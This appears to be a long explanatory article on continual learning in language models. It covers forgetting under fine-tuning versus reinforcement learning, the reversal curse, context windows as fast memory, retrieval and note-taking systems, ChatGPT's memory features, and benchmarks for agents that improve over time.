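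Networks that Ramasesh and colleagues trained from scratch forgot more than pretrained ones, and making them larger did not clearly reduce forgetting. Pretraining probably helps because it gives a network features, such as fur or wheels, that are useful for many later tasks, so the network has less to change. McClelland's network learned about a trout easily for the same reason. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks had more distinct codes for different kinds of object, which fits French's view that overlapping codes cause forgetting.

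Pretraining reduces forgetting less when the new tasks have little in common. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021), pretrained models forgot more over a diverse series of tasks than over a series of similar ones. Pretraining may not always be necessary to prevent forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a small test of robot-control models trained from scratch. A measure of forgetting fell from 0.11 in the smallest model to −0.05 in the largest, so the largest got slightly better at its old tasks.

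### Knowledge that survives out of reach

A model can also stop giving the right answers without losing the knowledge behind them. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on one set of material fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. The researchers doubted that so few steps could erase so much, so they retrained the model on half of the old material and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the knowledge would score close to zero on this test. They concluded that most of the apparent forgetting was not a loss of knowledge.

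Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this can happen. They trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, drawing the answers for each group from separate lists. For example, everyone in group A might come from Boston or Lima, and everyone in group B from Cairo or Oslo. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared, and then slowly declined.

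The collapse happened because training pushed the model's internal codes for all the facts in the same direction, towards answers like Cairo and Oslo. The codes for group A kept their positions relative to each other, but the model now favoured answers from the wrong list. Recovery began once the model had learned to tell the new people apart. Part of the network keeps the size of each code fixed, so a large shared shift left less room for the details of each person, and training reduced the shift. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline was a real loss, caused by small changes to the codes for individual facts.

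Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. When they trained it on facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew fell and then partly recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover, but removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of it. They think the results differed because a product's name gives a clue to its manufacturer, as a car's name suggests the carmaker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. If they are right, the regularities that help a model generalise to new facts can also stop it from recalling old facts it still stores.

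Real loss can take much longer than the change in behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial language and then on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules. But for far longer they could still interpret those rules when they met them in a text. The number of steps before each change depended on the learning rate:

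$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{knowledge}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

When the learning rate is cut to a tenth, a model needs ten times as many steps to change its behaviour but a hundred times as many to lose the underlying knowledge. This suggests that slow learning protects old knowledge even after allowing for the extra steps, which is consistent with CLS theory's account of the neocortex. The measurements come from an artificial language, but Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model that learned two human languages and was then trained on only one.

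Knowledge that a model retains but no longer uses is easier to restore than knowledge it has lost. But retained knowledge of French doesn't help a user whose assistant has stopped answering in French.

### What fine-tuning costs

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much accuracy models lose on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They trained two open models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on one task at a time: following instructions, answering general knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. The supervised examples came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers and earned a reward for each correct one. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new task and the average accuracy lost on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

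| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
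| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning could cause severe forgetting. After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's score on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the model scored 42.0%.

Forgetting depended mainly on who wrote the answers the model trained on. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting if the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Training on answers it had written only once, at the start, did not limit forgetting as well.

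### How far the model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, and proposed a way to predict the loss. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's answers on the new task, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) is the probability after fine-tuning. The result is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and large if the fine-tuned model almost never gives answers that the original often gave.

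One of their experiments used a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct. Suppose the network starts by answering "2" 60% of the time, "4" 30% of the time and "3" (which is wrong) 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so it might end at 66%, 33% and 1%. The KL divergence is then

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.66} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.33} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 0.14$$

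If every supervised example gives the answer "4", training might instead end at 1%, 98% and 1%. The network is again right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is about 2.33, because training has suppressed a correct answer that the network used to give most often.

Across many training runs in this experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot of a separate task, recognising clothes. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%, including one that gave more importance to the weights that mattered for the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also built supervised labels that minimised the divergence, and training on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

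The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning would have surprised many researchers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the two methods reduce different KL divergences between the model and an ideal set of answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model cover every answer in the set, while reinforcement learning makes it concentrate on the answers the set favours, which might seem more likely to leave old ones behind. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves. Reinforcement learning forgot slightly more when the model was a single curve that had to move to the new task. But when the model had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve and left the old one largely unchanged. A language model is probably more like the second case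 because it already does many different things.

### Where large models still forget

The benefits of size did not show up in one direct test on language models. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights to answer science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three had to lose a substantial part of those abilities to reach high accuracy on the new task. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) did find more forgetting in smaller models and with larger fine-tuning sets. However, it measured how well models predicted their original training text, which can change differently from their ability to answer questions or write code.

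KL divergence does not always predict forgetting reliably. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. One small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own earlier answers and 28.9 after training on a larger model's answers, even though its KL divergence was lower when it trained on its own. In their simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

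Standard tests may miss some of the forgetting. A model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same average score as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore separately counts the questions that a model used to get right and now gets wrong. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most earlier studies tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use.

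Developers still take precautions against forgetting, which suggests that large models still forget. Lampinen mentions mid-training, fine-tuning methods that change only some of the weights, and a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Another is to mix old data into the new, as *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* did by taking 1% of the training mixture from pretraining text. Repeated updates can cause harm even with protection. In the Berkeley group's experiment with monthly copies of Wikipedia, updating the model with a method designed to limit forgetting still halved its score on facts that had not changed.

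### Planned training and unplanned experience

Experts can now add skills to a large pretrained model with little forgetting, if they choose the data and method carefully. They can test the model after each stage and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Nobody has shown that a model can safely learn from whatever its users tell it.

This difference matters in the example of the woman whose sister, Ana, is allergic to peanuts. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, but a model that has never heard of Ana would almost never guess her allergy, so there would be nothing to reward. Supervised training on the woman's message could teach the model the fact, but this method causes more forgetting. Over thousands of such updates, the slow erosion that Palit and Luo found would also have time to build up. Large models therefore weaken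 the case for a separate store more for skills, which they can practise, than for facts that come up only once.

Lampinen thinks the bigger unsolved problem is positive transfer. There is no general method for carrying what a model learns in its context window into later work, and models don't always learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect from what they already know. Size also helps with transfer. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2021 study in which larger models benefited more from pretraining when they learned a new task. But this is transfer from pretraining to one task, and it does not show that a model would get faster at learning with each new task.

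## The context window as a fast memory

A fact that comes up only once is hard to train into a model's weights, but the model can use it immediately if it is in the context window. Several researchers have compared the context window to the hippocampus, which plays a similar role in the brain according to CLS theory.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of human social norms that models each person as a language model with a store of memories. It likens pretraining to the slow learning of the neocortex, in-context learning to the fast learning of the hippocampus, and fine-tuning to consolidation. In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. If her context includes a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she eats the banana. If there is a plate in place of the banana,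 she doesn't need a memory to know that she shouldn't eat the plate, because her weights already hold that kind of general knowledge.

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI, instead compares the hippocampus to databases and other stores outside the model. It compares an AI agent's working memory to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which keeps goals and plans in mind. People with hippocampal damage provide some support for this distinction, since they can usually hold a phone number in mind for as long as they concentrate on it. A context window that empties at the end of a session resembles working memory in how briefly it lasts, but it is more like the hippocampus in how much it can hold and how a model finds things in it.

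### Attention as lookup

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that look things up in their context window by a process called attention. As the model reads a token, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers from it, a key and a value. The key works like a label for finding the token later, and the value is the information the token will supply. When the model works on a later token, each layer computes a third list, the query, from that token and compares the query with all the keys it has stored.

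Write q for the query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and d for the number of entries in each key. Attention gives every stored token a share, a, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The first formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Because it uses exponentials, a modestly higher score gets a much larger share.

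Suppose a woman has told a chatbot about her sister's peanut allergy and Tuesday's dinner, and the model is now choosing an ingredient for dessert. In this example, the first entry in each key means "about Ana" and the second means "about food", though real keys are much longer and rarely so easy to read. The query is (2, 2, 0, 0), roughly "food for Ana". Since d is 4, each score is the dot product divided by √4, or 2.

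| Stored token | Key | Score | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sister | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.117 | (0, 10) |
| peanuts | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.867 | (10, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.016 | (5, 5) |

The output is about (8.7, 1.3), which is close to the value for "peanuts". A vaguer query of (2, 0, 0, 0), meaning only "about Ana", would match "sister" and "peanuts" equally well, so the output would be (5, 5), an even blend of their values.

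This process has two of the properties that CLS theory attributes to the hippocampus. It stores things in one shot, since a token's key and value can be used after the model reads the token once. It also does a kind of pattern completion, because a query that resembles part of what the model has read can retrieve the rest. In later layers, for example, the value stored at "peanuts" can include information from the words around it, such as whose allergy it is. Leibo and colleagues cite a mathematical result that attention is equivalent to a prominent model of how the hippocampus and neocortex interact. But the equivalence is between two sets of equations, and it doesn't show how well either describes real neurons.

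In the hippocampus, storing a new event interferes with memories that have overlapping codes. A transformer gives each token its own slot, so adding a token does not change the earlier keys and values. Interference occurs during recall instead, when several keys resemble the query and the output blends their values.

The likeness also fails in what happens afterwards, because nothing replays the contents of a context window to the weights before the session ends.

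### Facts that work in only one direction

Experiments have found that it matters a great deal whether a fact is in the context window or the weights, so the window is more than a temporary substitute for the weights. Reversed facts are the simplest case.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each of the 30 facts in a set in 30 different ways, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model answered new questions about the description with the right name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

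The cause lies in what the training rewards. Write A for the name and B for the description. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the reverse question depends on the probability of A after B. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A consistent reasoner who learns that Barrington directed the film will also think of her when asked who directed it. When the training text names Barrington first, gradient descent adjusts the model's prediction of the film from her name, but it has no step that also adjusts the prediction of her name from the film.

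Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues are cautious about this result because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact in its context window, where both halves of the fact are stored and a query that matches one can lead to the other.

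Park takes reversal failures as a sign that models lack semantic memory. Later work attributes them to the training data instead. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to word order and finds that it largely disappears when the training data includes both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the training data of a model with a billion weights and raised its accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%.

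However, a model that answers in both directions may have stored two separate facts instead of one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words in sentences. One version of this training raised reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities to 86.4%, and another raised it to 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name, so the models had to practise predicting the name to recall it. Inside the models, the codes for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart. The researchers concluded that the models had probably stored two separate entries, although they looked only for linear connections between the codes and could have missed a more complicated one. This gives some support to Park's side of the dispute, at least for models with up to four billion weights, the largest size tested.

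### Learning from context and learning from training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning on a wider range of inferences than reversals. In one condition, they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents. In the other, they put the same documents in its context window, all of them if possible.

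The model chose the right name for Berglund's celebrities nearly every time when the information was in its context, and almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question. The model also did better with the information in context on syllogisms, which required combining two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

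The gap narrowed when the facts supported one another. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this data. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, can also use the wings to infer that an eagle is a bird. Context hardly helped on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the model had seen only one fact.

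Fine-tuning often worked better than keeping the documents in context once the training data also included inferences drawn from them. To produce these inferences, the researchers had a model read the documents in context and write out what followed, including the reversals. So the weights can hold this knowledge in a flexible form if the training data includes its implications. All of these results come from one model, which Google has since replaced several times, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder than ordinary work would be.

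### Latent learning

A second paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), connects these failures to an old finding about rats. Rats that explore a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water in it. If researchers put them back later when they are hungry, they run straight to the food. The rats had learned where the food was before they needed it, which psychologists call latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus and the area around it impaired this ability in some experiments but not in others.

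The paper argues that neural networks mostly lack latent learning, and its clearest test uses codebooks. Each of 4,096 codebooks assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two kinds of text: definitions that listed a codebook's pairs, and examples that used a codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, they left certain pairs out of the examples, so those pairs appeared only in the definitions.

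The trained model could recite those definitions, and it could encode messages with the missing pairs if the definition was in its context window. But when it had to use those pairs from memory, it scored close to zero. The same thing happened with reversals. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200 of them, and it still failed to reverse those 200.

They then gave the model a stand-in for episodic memory. Before each problem, a program placed a few texts from the training data, at least one of them relevant, in the context window. This solved most of the problem for both the codebooks and the reversals. In a simulated maze, the agent had to reach objects it had often passed but never had as a goal. Retrieved episodes helped there too, but the agent still did much worse than on familiar goals.

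Besides storing episodes, the model had to learn how to use them. For this it needed training texts in which one part helped to predict another, such as a fact followed by its reverse. Without such texts, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals and 6% of the held-out encodings right.

McClelland co-wrote both papers, and the second gives CLS theory a new argument for a fast store, separate from catastrophic forgetting. Even a network that forgot nothing might be unable to apply what it knew to a question it hadn't practised, but could do so if the original episode were retrieved. Training on written-out inferences is an alternative, but someone has to guess in advance which inferences will be useful. The woman who mentioned Ana's allergy could later want a dessert, a restaurant or a birthday present, and a stored record of the conversation can be used for any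 of these.

This supports giving the model a store of events to consult, but it is little help in working out how to build one. The program that selected the texts had information about which ones were relevant. A working assistant would have to find the right episode among thousands, a problem that Lampinen and colleagues deliberately did not address.

### How much a window can hold

The simplest way to avoid searching for the right episode is to keep everything in the window. Windows have grown quickly. According to *The million token models*, GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens in 2023, and by early 2026 several leading models could take a million. In September 2026, *Context window and pricing comparison* listed 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The seller LLM Gateway offers Grok 4.1 Fast with two million.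 Meta advertises ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but independent tests suggest its recall gets worse past one million.

Models don't always use a long window well. Finding one distinctive sentence in a long text is fairly easy, so OpenAI designed a harder test, MRCR. In one version, as CodingFleet explains, the text contains eight very similar items, such as poems on the same topic, and the model has to find a particular one, such as the fourth. Attention should work poorly here because the keys for similar poems are likely to resemble each other.

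*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports scores on this test for two ranges of text length. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The new model removed most of the decline, which counts against the claim that long windows are bound to be unreliable. But the test only requires the model to find something that is already in the text, not to work out what the eight poems have in common or how the writer's style changed between the first and the last.

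Lampinen and colleagues had this second kind of problem. Adding more documents to Gemini 1.5 Flash's context window caused interference, so for their largest sets they included only an eighth of the documents. Newer models may be less prone to interference, but we can't tell from MRCR scores whether they are.

Long windows also use a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep a key and a value for every token in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers, and each number normally takes two bytes. The total for one token is

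$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

This model's window holds about 131,000 tokens, so the keys and values for a full window take up about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's eight billion weights, which take up 16. A window of a million tokens would need 131 gigabytes, about eight times as much as the weights. Thousands of users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own keys and values.

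Engineers can reduce this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, on a family of open models from Google, refers to a "memory explosion" in long contexts. In most Gemma 4 models, five out of every six layers attend only to recent tokens and don't need to keep older ones, so only one layer in six has direct access to distant ones. Combined with other savings, such as using the same numbers as both key and value in the remaining layers, this cuts the memory for those layers by up to 37.5%.

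Processing time grows faster with text length than memory use does. Each new token's query is compared with every earlier key, so reading a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons in the layers that attend to the whole text. Providers avoid repeating this work by saving the keys and values between requests. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million saved tokens, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Consulting a million tokens of records for each of 100 questions would cost $800 at the first price and about $20 at the second.

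### Whether longer windows could replace consolidation

Hassabis complained in 2026 that ever longer context windows are a brute-force solution, because the model has to search everything in them for each decision. The brain, by contrast, is selective about what it replays.

One could reply that a very large context window may be enough. A million tokens is about 750,000 words. If an office worker reads and writes 20,000 words a day, that is almost two months of work, and ten million tokens would cover a year and a half. An assistant with all of that text in its window could look up the exact record of any conversation, without the risk of forgetting that comes with changing its weights. The experiments on reversals and codebooks suggest that it would also use the information more flexibly than if it had been trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues cite several studies in which models kept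 improving as researchers put hundreds or thousands of examples in the window, so models may be able to learn skills as well as facts from context.

The reply is much weaker for video. At Hassabis's figure of 20 minutes of video per million tokens, an eight-hour day would take 24 million tokens, and a month of working days about 500 million. A robot, or an assistant that watches its user's screen, would have to discard or compress nearly everything it saw.

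Consolidation saves space, and it also builds general knowledge that helps with new experiences. An assistant with fixed weights would have to work out the lessons of the past year again from the record each time it needed them. It might do this well, but it would be no better at understanding new material afterwards.

Lampinen suggests in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the choice between a longer context window and fine-tuning may be a product of how engineers build language models. These models have a sharp boundary between the context and the weights, while brains have no boundary that sharp. Connections between neurons can change for milliseconds or for a lifetime, and episodic memory works over periods from a minute to many years. Effective continual learning might need several kinds of learning that overlap in this way, in which case neither a longer window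 nor occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

A direct test would give two copies of the same model a year of records from a real job. One copy would keep the records in its context window, and the other would train on them and start each task with an empty window. Both would have the same budget. Researchers would then ask both copies about details that came up once and about patterns spread over many months, such as which kinds of proposal a client tends to reject. They would also ask about a new project that resembled earlier ones. They would repeat the test after one month, three months and so on.

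If the copy with the long window kept improving as the record grew, and learned the new project as quickly as the trained copy, there would be little reason to consolidate anything in a job like this one. Hassabis would have the better case if the long-window copy's answers about patterns stopped improving after a few months, or if only the trained copy got faster at new projects. The closest test so far is the comparison on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Putting the material in context worked better in most of those tests, but the documents were short and about invented facts, and there was no new project to learn at the end.

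## Retrieval, written notes and memory tools

Even a context window of a million tokens is too small for everything an assistant might see in a year, so many deployed systems store records outside the model and retrieve a small part at a time. The weights stay fixed, so the system carries information between sessions only as stored data, usually text.

### Finding the right passage

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval program splits the stored documents or conversations into passages, often a few hundred words long. A separate neural network, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Its developers train it so that passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The program saves the vectors alongside the passages.

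When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The program then compares this vector, q, with the vector p of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The program puts the highest-ranking passages in the context window with the question, and the model answers using both.

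Suppose an assistant has saved three remarks by the woman whose sister, Ana, is allergic to peanuts. The three numbers in each vector here stand for family, food and travel. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. The last two columns give each remark's similarity to two questions, whose vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

| Stored remark | Vector | "What dessert can I make for Ana?" | "What dessert should I make tonight?" |
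|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to peanuts | (2, 2, 0) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| I loved that lemon tart | (0, 3, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Ana's flight lands in Madrid | (1, 0, 3) | 0.14 | 0.00 |

If there is room for only one remark, the system retrieves the one about the allergy for the first question but the one about the lemon tart for the second, even if Ana is coming tonight. Real systems insert more than one passage, but a year of conversations could contain hundreds of remarks about food that match the second question better than the allergy does. A model that can run its own searches could look up who is coming to dinner and then what they can't eat, but it would first have to infer that there might be something to find.

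Splitting the text into passages also causes problems. If one passage ends with "My sister Ana is coming" and the next begins with "She can't eat peanuts", the second doesn't mention Ana. Programs often overlap neighbouring passages to make this less likely.

Storing a new passage leaves the old ones intact, so retrieval avoids catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. But Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that the stability-plasticity dilemma returns in another form. They tested agents (models that take actions, such as moving objects or running programs) on sequences of tasks in two simulated environments. The context window has limited room, so old and new experiences compete for space in it, and a memory that never gets in has no effect on what the agent does.

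### Notes, skills and summaries

Raw records are bulky and repetitive, so many systems have the model write notes. During or at the end of a task, the software tells the model to record whatever will be useful later and saves the result in a file. At the start of the next session, the software either copies the file into the context window or gives the model a tool for opening and searching it. Anthropic's memory tool, released to developers in 2025, works in the second way. Claude can view, create, edit and delete files in a folder that the developer's own software stores.

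Newer models seem to benefit more from their notes. When Anthropic had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved the earlier Claude Opus 4.8's.

The notes that models write have also changed. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* summarises an experiment by Lance Martin in which three Claude models kept notes while answering questions about an unfamiliar database. Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and guesses, such as that a column might have a different name, and rarely used them again. Opus 4.7 built a reference guide and marked what it was unsure of, but typically verified only about 17% of it. Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned what it learned into general rules. These percentages don't measure how many questions the models answered correctly.

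A model can also ruin its notes when it rewrites them. The website jc-aiwiki describes a case from the paper on ACE, a memory system, in which one rewrite cut a set of notes from about 18,000 tokens to 122. ACE reduces this risk by adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting everything. The website also advises people to delete any note they can't trace to the outcome that led to it.

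Some notes describe procedures, such as how to prepare an office's monthly report, and may include a program to run. Developers call these skills. In a common design, the model first sees only each skill's name and a one-line description, and it opens the full file when a task requires it. A long list of skills therefore takes up little of the context window.

Google Research's *ReasoningBank* describes a system that saves general lessons from an agent's failures as well as its successes. Some earlier systems recorded detailed sequences of actions, which are hard to apply to a different task, or focused on successes. Google's agents succeeded more often at web browsing and software engineering with the saved lessons, and took fewer steps. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests this kind of learning with five series of 100 tasks. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can write or revise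 its skills, and the researchers compare its results with those of an agent that does every task independently. The paper reports that stronger models benefited more reliably from maintaining skills.

A skill file contains only what the model managed to put into words, while a human skill such as riding a bicycle includes knowledge that is hard to describe. The model also has to read the instructions again each time, however often it has used the skill before.

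Automatic summaries let a long session continue when the context window is nearly full. The model writes a summary of the session so far, and the software replaces the older text with it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both do this.

Park's objection to selecting memories too early applies to summaries. If the woman mentions Ana's peanut allergy while planning a trip to Spain, the summary might keep the dates, the budget and the fact that her sister is coming, but leave out the allergy. Software can reduce the damage by also saving the full transcript for the model to search later.

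### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

ChatGPT combines several of these methods. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in autumn 2026, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for this material only when doing so is likely to improve a response, and it doesn't keep every detail of every conversation.

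ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in 2024, are separate facts that a user asks it to remember or that it saves on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which collects useful information from past chats, and in 2026 it released a stronger version. OpenAI says dreaming continually combines information from many conversations without the user having to ask. The name brings to mind replay during sleep, but dreaming produces up-to-date context for later chats and doesn't change the model's weights.

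OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to recall facts, follow users' preferences and stay current. A record that someone is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, for example, is out of date once Saturday has passed. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's results for all three goals. From 2025 to 2026, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Accuracy over time improved the most, but ChatGPT still failed about a quarter of those tests.

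Users can read, correct or delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. They can also turn memory off or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to it. Parents and workplace administrators control some of the settings.

Deleting a fact completely takes more work, because it may be stored in several places. The woman would have to remove Ana's allergy from the summary, the saved memories, the original chat and any files or connected apps that mention it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. The summary is incomplete, and the list of sources under a response may not include everything that influenced it.

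Anthropic and Google added comparable features to Claude and Gemini in 2025. Claude writes a summary of past chats that the user can read and edit, and keeps a separate summary for each project. Gemini can also refer to past chats, unless the user turns this off.

What people tell a chatbot can still affect the weights of a later model through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. All users would share that later model, and the training isn't meant to give it a record of one user's personal details, such as facts about her sister.

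### Testing whether agents improve

An assistant that saves and retrieves a record of a user's allergy has remembered something, but it has not necessarily become better at anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction. A system can update its stored records, find the right one or score higher on a single task without any lasting change in how it behaves. An improvement must last, carry over to other tasks and be revised when the world changes.

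Most tests of AI can't detect this because they start every task afresh. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six series of 12 to 120 related tasks. They cover software repairs, radio signals, patient survival, a database, poker and furniture sales. Each series has a hidden structure, such as a poker opponent's habit of never folding, that an agent can discover from feedback or the data and then use. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

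In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

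To measure learning, the researchers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its memory from task to task, and in the other they wipe the memory after every task. The gain is the difference between the two average scores, as a share of the room for improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

On the database, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with its memory and 0.205 without it, out of a maximum of 1. It therefore improved by 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, a gain of about 44%. A model that learned nothing would have a gain of zero, even if its score were high.

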